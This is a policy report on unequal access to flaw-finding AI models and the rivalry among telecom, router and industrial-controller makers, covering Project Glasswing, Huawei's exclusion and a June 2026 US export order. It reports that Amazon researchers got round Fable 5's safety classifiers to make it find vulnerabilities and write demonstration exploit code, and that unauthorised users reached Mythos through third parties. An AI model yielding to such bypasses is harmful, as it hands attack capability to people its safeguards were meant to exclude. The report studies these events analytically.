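# Unequal access to AI vulnerability discovery and the rivalry over network and industrial equipment

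## How access to flaw-finding AI could become a lever over equipment makers

Mobile networks, internet routers and the controllers in water works and power grids all run on software. Some of the mistakes in that software are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to break into a machine, read what passes through it or shut it down. Skilled people used to find them slowly, one product at a time. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that lets only approved organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of vulnerabilities. OpenAI soon released its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on similarly narrow terms. Everyone else lacks access to such models, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

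The United States and several European governments already limit the business of Huawei, the Chinese company that is the largest maker of telecom equipment. If Cisco can search its own products for flaws with the best tool available and Huawei cannot, customers might shift from Huawei to Cisco, and whoever controls access to the tool would have leverage over both companies. Whether this happens in practice depends on how makers fix flaws and how customers buy equipment.

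### One router and its patch

The TP-Link Archer AX21 is a home Wi-Fi router that sold for under $90. In December 2022, contestants at Pwn2Own Toronto, a competition for finding flaws in commercial products, broke into it through a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. In March 2023, TP-Link published a patch, a corrected version of the router's built-in software (firmware). The flaw then became an N-day, publicly known but still open on every router whose owner had not installed the patch. Duo's *Mirai Botnet Attackers Exploit TP-Link Router Bug* reports that from 11 April, researchers at the security company Trend Micro saw attackers using the flaw to add routers to Mirai, a network of hijacked devices used to knock websites offline.

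Reporters often confuse zero-days with N-days. The Record headlined its story *Mirai botnet hackers targeting TP-Link router zero-day vulnerability*, although the patch was already out. The difference matters to owners, who can do little about a zero-day but can fix an N-day in a few minutes. TP-Link sent the new firmware to routers linked to its cloud service, but other owners had to download it themselves. The company warned in its *Official Statement on Archer AX21 Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2023-1389)* that the flaw would remain until they did. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given device. It may be a day for an attentive owner, but for someone who never opens the settings page, it lasts as long as the router is in use.

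### Who sells the equipment

Five companies dominate mobile networks: Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Together they took 96 percent of worldwide revenue from radio access networks, the masts and base stations that phones connect to, in the first half of 2026, according to the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026). Omdia ranked Huawei first worldwide in 2025 and second to Ericsson outside China (TelecomTV, *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*, 2026). Huawei led in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia, but was not among the top three in North America. Operators rarely change supplier. Early 5G equipment had to work with the 4G equipment already on the mast, so a network's 4G supplier tended to supply its 5G equipment too.

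Cisco sells routers mainly to companies and network operators, while TP-Link, which began in China, and the American firm Netgear sell them mainly to homes and small offices. A household typically keeps a router until it breaks or the internet provider sends another. According to the compliance site Sorena, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or longer if people can reasonably expect to keep using the product. The five-year minimum does not apply to products with a shorter expected life.

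Industrial controllers are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Global Market Insights, a market-research firm, valued the market for them at $11.7 billion in 2025 and estimated that Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and ABB held 77 percent of it, with Siemens above 20 percent. None of the five is Chinese, though Chinese makers such as SUPCON also compete. A plant may run the same controller for fifteen years or more, because replacing it means stopping the process it controls.

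Buyers in these markets can compare prices and speeds, but they cannot see how many undiscovered flaws a product has. European Union legislators gave users' lack of information as one of two reasons for passing the Cyber Resilience Act. The UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019) describes how operators play vendors off against each other on price, and how vendors may then save on things that are "difficult to observe", including security. A tool that made security visible could therefore change what vendors compete on, even if nobody used it for geopolitical ends.

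### The argument in four claims

For restricted access to work as a lever, four things have to be true.

1. Some vendors get much better scanning than others.
2. Their products become measurably safer.
3. Buyers or regulators notice and switch.
4. The excluded side cannot catch up or learn the same things another way.

Claim 1 looks the safest. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the project growing from roughly 50 partners in April to about 200 in June, with the newcomers spread over more than 15 countries and some of them in communications and hardware. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, expects the limits on access to entrench the big vendors' existing advantages. But the claim depends on how much more a Mythos-class model (one about as good at finding flaws as Mythos Preview) finds in a given piece of firmware than the best model an excluded vendor can rent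 or download, which a membership list doesn't measure. A side-by-side test would confirm the claim if the margin were wide and refute it if the margin were narrow. There is some reason to expect a narrow margin, because Tech Jacks Solutions, a small security site, reports that Vidoc Security Lab reproduced Mythos findings with public models. This is thin evidence, since a lab repeating a published result already knows there is something to find.

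The headline numbers make Claim 2 look easier to establish than it is. By June 2026 Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic named verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. As with the flaw in the Archer, the maker has to fix each one and the owner then has to install the fix. If most of a vendor's customers run firmware from three years ago, the vendor could fix a thousand flaws in the current version and leave those customers as exposed as before. However, many partners now use the model to write patches and to check code before release. Customers never have to wait for or install patches for flaws caught that early.

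"Measurably" is also a problem. Published vulnerabilities are the easiest thing to count, but a company that searches hard will publish more of them than one that doesn't, so the safer vendor will look worse for a while. Better evidence would be the rate of successful attacks per installed device, or the number of serious flaws that outsiders still find after a vendor has finished its own scan. If those numbers fell for vendors with vetted access but not for comparable vendors without it, the claim would stand. Better scanning would help customers very little if attackers kept using N-days against unpatched machines.

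On buyers switching (claim 3), writers at Just Security foresee a possible "widespread migration" to a few trusted companies with early access to powerful models. They mainly mean cloud-based services, and a telecom operator cannot switch its mast equipment in the same way. Before Mythos existed, Britain had something close to a test of whether evidence of flaws makes buyers switch. A special centre examined Huawei's code for years, and in 2018 and 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering defects and offered only "limited assurance" about the risk. Yet in 2019 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport put Huawei's share of the country's 4G access equipment at about 35 percent and of its full-fibre equipment at about 45 percent. Its officials expected operators to use significantly more Huawei equipment for 5G. Good public evidence of bad code did not by itself make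 operators switch, and it took later government orders to remove the equipment.

Sales figures for 2026 provide little more than a baseline for this claim. *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (IEEE ComSoc, 2026) reports that, outside China, Huawei and Cisco both gained share of telecom equipment revenue in the first half of the year, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. Cisco was a launch partner in Glasswing, while Huawei, as a Chinese company, is an excluded vendor, meaning that law, policy or the developer's terms keep it out. One company with access and one without it therefore both gained share. Differences in product mix and regional demand explain part of the shift, and access began only in April, too late to affect contracts already signed. The claim would be confirmed if buyers asked bidders for AI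 scanning results in tenders, or if market share moved after such results came out in ways that price could not explain. A regulator's ban based on national origin would not count, because the regulator would have issued it regardless of the scan results.

Whether claim 4 holds depends on how long the lead lasts. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which would end its lead between December 2026 and June 2027. The Chinese security firm 360 unveiled its own flaw-finding system that same month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*). Separate searchers also tend to find the same flaws, which specialists call rediscovery. At the Toronto contest, three teams went after the same weak function in the Archer. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker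 News, 2026) reports that the two companies' models independently found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 18 years in the firmware that starts up computers. Both companies are American, so this isn't evidence about Chinese models, but it does suggest that one finder cannot count on being the only one to know about a flaw.

A lasting gap on common tests would support claim 4, and so would serious flaws in excluded vendors' products that only the other side knew about. The claim would be refuted by a comparable Chinese model, a comparable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), or proof that excluded parties learn as much by studying published patches. Even a real lead would have to last longer than a purchasing cycle to matter much. Operators choose network equipment for many years at a time, so a vendor that catches up in 2027 will have lost, at most, the contracts its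 customers signed before then.

### Bad code and the government behind the supplier

People distrust equipment because the supplier writes bad code or because the supplier's government could order the supplier to act against its customers, and the debate often confuses these two concerns. Scanning can reveal a good deal about the code, but it cannot establish what a government will do.

A 2019 analysis published by Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport assessed faults in telecom equipment separately from back doors, which are hidden functions planted on purpose. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, rated the potential impact of faults from "moderate" to "very high" depending on the vendor, and judged Huawei's engineering more likely than its rivals' to cause systemic failures. It rated the risk from back doors "moderate", partly because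 attackers have easier routes. Russian attackers, for example, had already targeted British telecom networks that contained no Russian equipment. The centre rated the risk from vendors' administrative access, the remote login that a supplier's engineers use to maintain a network, higher, at "high". Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, the state could direct Huawei, or a single employee without the company's knowledge. British officials conceded that most states have laws of this kind, though the rule of law and oversight around them differ. They concluded that technical fixes alone could not manage the risks.

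Lawmakers also distinguish technical security from non-technical risks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states may not set extra cybersecurity requirements for the sale of compliant products, but the European Union left them free to restrict suppliers on "non-technical factors". The think tank CEPA notes that the American ban on Huawei and ZTE networks likewise rested on what Chinese law could compel the companies to do.

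*Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* by Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, makes the best case for the opposite view. It argues that a Chinese maker could hardly hide a back door from Mythos-class models, and that a company that refused to fix a discovered one would permanently lose its customers' trust. The maker's inside knowledge of its product would stop being an advantage once everybody could examine that product equally well. Companies could then go back to choosing each product on cost and performance, and import bans by country of origin would lose much of their security rationale.

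Scanning firmware works for the code a buyer already has. It works less well for next month's update, which the same supplier writes, and Eoyang's own editor objects that nobody yet knows whether a 2027 model could plant something that a 2026 model would miss. A firmware scan also doesn't cover the remote login that worried the British centre more than back doors did. A government can also order its companies to stop deliveries. Eoyang's argument assumes that Mythos-class models are widely available, but access to them gives leverage over equipment makers only while they are scarce. If Eoyang turns out to be right, that leverage will disappear, along with some of the reasons for banning Chinese equipment.

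### Searching a rival's product

A company with access to these models can look for flaws in its own products to fix them, or in a competitor's products to use against it. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* quotes Anthropic listing "black box testing of binaries", which means testing finished software without seeing its source code, among the uses it expected of its partners. A company could test a competitor's router this way after buying one, and routers are widely sold. Anthropic offers the model to partners for work on their own foundational systems, so only the programme's rules, and how well Anthropic enforces them, keep a vendor from using it on a rival's firmware.

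An excluded vendor is worse off than one that only lacks a good tool, because others may search its products before it can. The harm depends on what the finder does with a flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay, so the excluded vendor gets a free audit from its competitor and its products improve. A finder who publishes at once damages the vendor's reputation and exposes its customers. A finder who tells no one, or only a government, keeps a way into equipment that hospitals and power companies may be using, for as long as nobody else finds the same flaw.

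## Project Glasswing: who was given the tools

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners. Four make hardware (Cisco, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple), three run big cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), and two sell security (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Cisco makes routers and switches, and Broadcom's chips go into other companies' models, so network equipment was in the programme from the start. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders could identify only about a fifth of the members.

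Members could use Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for this and gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the preview period, members pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. According to *CEO Briefing* (2026), a note from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, tokens for such models cost about eight times as much as for earlier ones. The higher price might matter to a small maker of cheap home routers, though hardly to Cisco.

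### From a closed list to an application form

On 2 June about 150 more organisations joined. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) notes that the first wave consisted mainly of large technology companies and security firms. The second added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic again did not publish a list of the organisations.

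Public information about the second wave comes from press reports, ministries and the members themselves. BT was the first British company to confirm it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times named Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as members. South Korea's science ministry then confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency also had access, Reuters reported on 3 June.

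South Korea had worked to get access. In April, Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* quoted critics who warned that countries off the list could be left fully exposed to AI-driven hacking. The ministry asked about 30,000 companies to check their defences and pursued an agreement with Anthropic, which it expected to move forward once the company opened a Seoul office in June, according to DigitalToday. South Korea, a close American ally with a huge chip industry, thus waited eight weeks for access that Cisco had on the first day. Control over access gave some leverage, but over a friendly government rather than a rival's equipment makers.

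Anthropic then began to extend access beyond the project's members. On 21 August it started running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on the successor model, Mythos 5. A US government directive had suspended access to that model in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company considers the model most dangerous when a user can talk to it directly and steer it. Claude Security returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes for code that the customer owns, so any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use it. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products on the same principle.

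On 6 October Anthropic replaced the closed list with an application process. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens a model's blocks on security work for approved users, and divided it into three tiers. The tiers cover Mythos 5.1 and the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking whether reported flaws are real, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
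| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. Security requirements are stricter at higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. The upper tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lets the company narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

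The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, so a foreign equipment maker that wants it must now satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic. The government already knew what the models could do, having confirmed in June that testing with Mythos had uncovered vulnerabilities in secret government systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*). Anthropic expects the lowest tier to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

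The October rules also partly settle whether a company may search a rival's product. By default, members may work on their own code, products and infrastructure, and may do independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure. A router maker could apparently search a competitor's router for vulnerabilities, provided it told the competitor what it found. Anthropic keeps most members' data to watch for misuse, which gives it some chance of noticing a member that searches a rival's product and doesn't report what it finds.

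### Which network vendors have access

Cisco is the clear example of a large network vendor with access, because Anthropic named it at launch and its executives discuss the work openly. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, told reporters that Mythos scans large amounts of code much faster and helps experienced staff cut the number of false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Cisco has since published a specification that helps others build an evaluation system like its own.

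Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative* lists Samsung Electronics as a member, but Herald Business also reported that the company "could not confirm" this. SK Telecom, by contrast, announced its own membership. Samsung Electronics makes phones and memory chips as well as base stations, so even a confirmation would not show that anyone had scanned the base-station code.

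Nokia, Ericsson and the American router maker Juniper are not on Anthropic's published list, though any of them could be among the roughly 190 organisations that Anthropic has not named. Neither Nokia nor Ericsson appears to have made a public statement about access. None of the five companies that dominate mobile networks (Cisco is not one of them) has clearly confirmed access, and the two Chinese companies among the five cannot have it.

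When Glasswing had only its first partners, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, complained that excluding operators and their suppliers would leave telecom systems exposed while the big IT platforms fixed theirs. GSMA overlooked Cisco, a partner whose routers many operators use, but its complaint fits the makers of mobile equipment well, and operators depend on those makers for fixes. Operators aim to install a fix within 24 to 72 hours of a flaw's disclosure. GSMA expects attackers with similar models to shrink the safe period to minutes, which most operators cannot match.

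Since August, vendors outside Glasswing have been able to scan their own code with a Mythos-class model through Claude Security if they buy the Enterprise plan. Nokia and Ericsson could do so without announcing it, so Glasswing membership is a weaker guide to a European vendor's tools in December than it was in May. Almost nothing has changed for Chinese vendors.

### The ownership rule

Anthropic wrote the rule that excludes Huawei seven months before Glasswing existed. Its terms already barred use of its services in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies got around this by using subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban that September to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a barred jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned,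 directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one.

Anthropic gave two reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and Chinese companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. British officials cited the same risk from Chinese law to explain why they distrusted Huawei's remote access to networks, although Huawei was a supplier and these companies would be customers.

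The rule covers all of Anthropic's models, so Huawei and ZTE cannot use the public ones or Mythos. RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. Whether the rule applies to TP-Link is less clear, because it depends on who owns and controls a company, and TP-Link's Chinese origin does not establish that. Huawei does not appear to have responded publicly to its exclusion.

It is unclear how well the rule holds. RTÉ noted that some people in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and Anthropic's identity checks are partly meant to prevent this. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through third parties. Getting around the rule may be harder for a vendor than these cases suggest. To scan millions of lines of firmware week after week,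 Huawei would have to send proprietary source code to an American company through a disguised account, which its own security staff would presumably veto.

The October terms allow members to test their own infrastructure, which for a mobile operator includes any equipment bought from Huawei. If its supply contracts permit, an approved operator could therefore search Huawei's base stations for flaws with a model that Huawei cannot use. Huawei could fix any flaws the operator reported, but it would learn of them from a customer who may also be deciding whether to renew. Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss this consequence of the rule.

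### What the members found and what got fixed

Six weeks after launch, Anthropic reported that the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times the number it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic's update included no such figure for any maker of base stations, home routers or industrial controllers.

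Almost all of the 10,000 flaws remain secret to give users time to update. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Anthropic has described a few that maintainers have already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also found several flaws in the core of Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a computer. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine.

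Makers of routers and other small devices build firmware from Linux and libraries like wolfSSL. When volunteers fix such a library, the fix is free to everyone, including TP-Link and Huawei as well as Cisco, so some of what the restricted model finds reaches the excluded vendors. They still have to build the fix into their own firmware, and during that patch gap an attacker may use the published fix to find the flaw.

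The best-documented results come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. Of those, about 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had judged. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

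Anthropic said the number was low because the 90 days had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's public records in early September. Two months later the security firm VulnCheck, where Garrity works, counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project accounts for about 0.5 percent of the year's entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), and that attackers are known to have used only two of the project's vulnerabilities.

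Mozilla alone fixed 271, so the 217 can't be the total for the whole project, although *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented it that way. Anthropic's records seem to cover mainly what it reports to other people's projects, while a company that scans its own code can fix what it finds without reporting to anyone. Consistent with this, customers used Anthropic's public tool Claude Security, then running on the weaker Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in code they controlled.

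An equipment vendor's devices run both its own code and shared libraries. Cisco can fix its own code as fast as its engineers can work, but for a flaw in a shared library it must either wait for the library's volunteer maintainers or write the patch itself. Nobody outside the company can tell from these counts how many fixes Cisco has shipped because of Mythos.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

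The total of ten thousand flaws doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful public attempt to find out. The research group treated finding a flaw as a separate skill from exploiting one, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting vulnerabilities into one index and calculated the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's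 AI Security Institute, also reports the largest gains in simulated attacks with many steps, which again test attacking ability.

Finding flaws is harder to measure, because no public test is difficult enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted published vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations. Those rated high or critical were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better tool could explain the rise, but so could the $100 million in credits, because companies that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any capable model.

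The curl project is the cleanest check on whether Mythos Preview outperforms earlier tools. Its maintainers had already scanned curl, which moves data across the internet, with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier scanners. VulnCheck noted that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented. That claim has the same weakness as Vidoc's reproduction of Mythos findings.

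Curl may be an unfair test because it is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, unlike the firmware of a cheap router. A vendor that has never run an AI scanner would find many flaws with Mythos, but by Epoch AI's account it would also have found many with earlier models. Mythos mainly improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better by severity, which saves engineers' time, as Grieco of Cisco said. *Telecoms operators and vendors should prepare for the impact*, by telecom analysts at Analysys Mason, likewise describes Mythos as a gradual improvement in security skills.

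If Epoch AI is right, exclusion hurts Huawei less as a defender than the headlines imply. Huawei needs a model that is good at finding flaws to clean up its own code, and such models were available before April, some of them open-weight. It would need more engineers to sort through the results, but it has many. The larger gap is in exploiting flaws, which matters most to people attacking Huawei's equipment or deciding which of its flaws are dangerous. On this evidence, unequal access does more to threaten an excluded vendor's products than to give its competitors' products an advantage. However, Epoch AI's review dates from June and mostly covers the first Mythos model.

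### OpenAI's version

DigitalToday reports that OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives partners GPT-5.5-Cyber. Some South Korean companies joined it before their country got into Glasswing, when the programme offered an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Cyber. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* describes the group of partners as large.

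Outside testing suggests that GPT-5.5-Cyber is as good as Mythos at both finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI ranked the ordinary GPT-5.5 well below Mythos at exploiting flaws, but the results may differ because they concern different models. Either way, a vendor that Anthropic had left out could apply to a second American company, which weakens Anthropic's hold over Nokia or Ericsson. Neither company will serve Huawei, so the leverage over Chinese vendors depends on American developers all refusing to serve them, which they can do without an agreement.

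### Access as a selling point

Security companies already advertise their access. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, Secure.com announced its acceptance and called Anthropic's vetting an independent view of how Secure.com operates and "not a marketing badge". Cycode made a similar announcement. ArmorCode's product chief, Mark Lambert, told SecurityBrief that verified access lets its teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would. All three companies sell security as a service, and their customers will probably ask which models they use.

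An equipment maker would find the same boast more awkward. If it announced that the best available model had scanned a router, people would ask what the model found, and the answer might be several hundred flaws, some still unpatched on customers' machines. Cisco describes its access in terms of method and speed, which avoids the question.

GSMA recommends that operators ask their vendors about access to the leading models, their plans for finding flaws and how long fixes will take. Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest operators, is already discussing with its suppliers what needs fixing, its technology chief Randeep Sekhon said in TelecomLive's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ flags new cyber risks*. Neither GSMA's advice nor Airtel's talks make vetted access a condition of purchase. An operator that required it would exclude Huawei and ZTE because of their ownership,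 however secure their code is, unless it also accepted scans by a Chinese model.

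## The June 2026 US order suspending foreign access

Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly decided who could use its best models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department took over that decision, and for 18 days any foreigner needed a US licence to use them. Huawei and ZTE lost no access, because Anthropic's ownership rule already excluded them. The order instead affected American customers and the allied organisations that had joined Project Glasswing ten days earlier.

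### From launch to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

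At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick told the company to get a licence before it provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the order covered a customer in Seoul, a German engineer on a work visa in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check customers' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

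Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France. On 26 June Lutnick partly eased the restrictions, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

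| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with other Glasswing partners to follow |

Foreign partners therefore waited at least four days longer for Mythos 5 than the approved Americans. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over restoring the foreign partners' access, and it gave no date.

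### A licence requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. Exporters can usually look up whether a product needs a licence, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately notify a single company that it now needs one, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

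The bureau can send an "is informed" letter quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, don't have to approve it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no review by other departments had taken place or was required.

The order applied to foreign employees through the deemed export rule. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An American router maker would have had to keep its Indian or Chinese engineers off Mythos 5 or apply for a licence, even if they worked on the same firmware as American colleagues. Greenberg Traurig warned that the rule could also cover internal tools that pass foreign employees' requests to the model.

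It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, whereas a user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's parameters or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can obtain some of the technology indirectly through distillation, which means training its own model on huge numbers of answers from a better one. The essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judging the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

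The order was also much broader than the legal ground Lutnick gave for it. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, he cited a rule against exports that carry "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence. That rule covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to Britons and Canadians too. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked for the factual basis and whether the department had skipped a public notice that the Act requires for emerging technologies. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later.

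### Three accounts of the cause

Most accounts start with Amazon, a Glasswing partner and large investor in Anthropic. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the administration about the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports a similar account from an official, who said the government asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter after that failed.

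Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. It tested other models on the same flaws and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all identify them. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the test covers only the handful of flaws in Amazon's report. The company itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

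Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gives a second account, citing one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not say which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the order.

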